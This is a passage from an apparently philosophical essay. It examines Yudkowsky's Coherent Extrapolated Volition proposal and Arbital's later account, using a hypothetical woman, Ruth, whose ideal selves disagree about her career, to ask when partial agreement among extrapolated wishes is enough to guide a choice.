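He called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. He also saw that a wish to be a better person can reduce or increase spread. For example, a man torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But if Ruth doesn't know what kind of person she wants to be, her uncertainty carries over to hundreds of other decisions.

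The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which requires strong agreement without strong opposition. This doesn't require unanimity or follow a majority vote, so a weak, muddled preference shared by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Where wishes diverged, the AI would leave options open. If there were too much spread and muddle to tell what people wanted, it would leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down safely.

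Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. He thought this might be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying it. This caution is sensible when there are many alternatives, since ruling one out leaves plenty of others. It is less so when there are few. If strong objections from three of Ruth's selves were enough to block a life, the four who put the orchestra third could block it, and the three who put nursing third could block that. With car hire gone as well, only teaching would be left, and a series of cautious refusals would have chosen her career. (Yudkowsky didn't intend his AI to do this. He thought it should choose a few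 background rules for the world and not manage the details of people's lives.)

In the same essay, he stopped treating the rules about coherence as a fixed part of the design. He thought an AI required to seek compromise might find it almost impossible to replace a bad set of rules with a better one. He now wanted the AI to start by working out what procedure people would want, which might not involve extrapolating their wishes at all. He accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and was content with any that produced "a Nice Place to Live".

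That is a reasonable attitude for someone designing a machine, and Yudkowsky says that the result would have no moral authority. But if a theory grounds Ruth's good in her ideal selves' wishes, getting different results from different definitions is a problem for the theory.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, that human values may not converge and that such a system would be difficult to build. Yudkowsky conceded that with enough spread, it could be impossible to say what humanity wanted. But he thought a population might be easier to predict than an individual. For example, we might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something without knowing what any one of them would say. This could help an AI that serves billions of people, but Ruth can't use it to predict herself.

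Under Arbital's later account, the AI should act only where extrapolated wishes agree. If they agree that people shouldn't die but not about the best pizza toppings, the AI should keep people alive and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If the wishes don't agree about anything, the designers have probably chosen a silly definition and should think again.

This advice is sound if nearly everyone shares some wishes, but designers who keep changing the definition until they get agreement may also be choosing the result. Suppose each new definition is as likely to favour the orchestra as nursing, whatever Ruth is like. Someone who hopes for the orchestra and can try three definitions has a seven in eight chance of finding one that favours it. Yudkowsky foresaw this problem and suggested allowing the programmers about three tries, but certainly not sixteen. Arbital warns that after a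 dozen attempts, the definition that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

### When partial agreement is enough

People often help one another without first making anyone's preferences complete. Arbital describes a man who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could offer him all three at once and see which he takes, or work out which he would enjoy most. We could find out what he would ask for if he knew that his preferences were circular, and go back to the other methods if his answer depended on how we explained it. Or we could let him choose his own topping and make sure that the pizza isn't poisoned, since his preference about poison is clear.

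Ruth's ideal selves may likewise agree about what she should do next even though they disagree about her whole life. All seven would want her to turn down her uncle. They might also want her to ask the nursing school to hold her place for a year and to keep practising in the meantime, since this keeps open the life each of them favours. Such agreement is temporary, because the orchestra will eventually give the post to someone else, and the selves may disagree about how much Ruth should give up for more time.

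The agreement helps Ruth more when it leaves less unsettled. Suppose each ideal self gives its favourite life 80 points, the worst of the three remaining lives 70, and car hire 10. By turning down her uncle, Ruth secures at least 60 of the 70 points between the best life and the worst, by every self's scoring. She can then choose almost freely among the other three, because no ideal self would consider the result a disaster. This doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's, since the proportion would be the same on any scale a self used.

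But suppose each self gives the worst of the three remaining lives only 15 points. Refusing the car-hire firm then secures just 5 of the 70 points. The ideal selves agree on as much as before, and Ruth still knows that she should refuse the firm, but the other 65 points depend on which of the three remaining lives she chooses, and the selves can't settle that for her.
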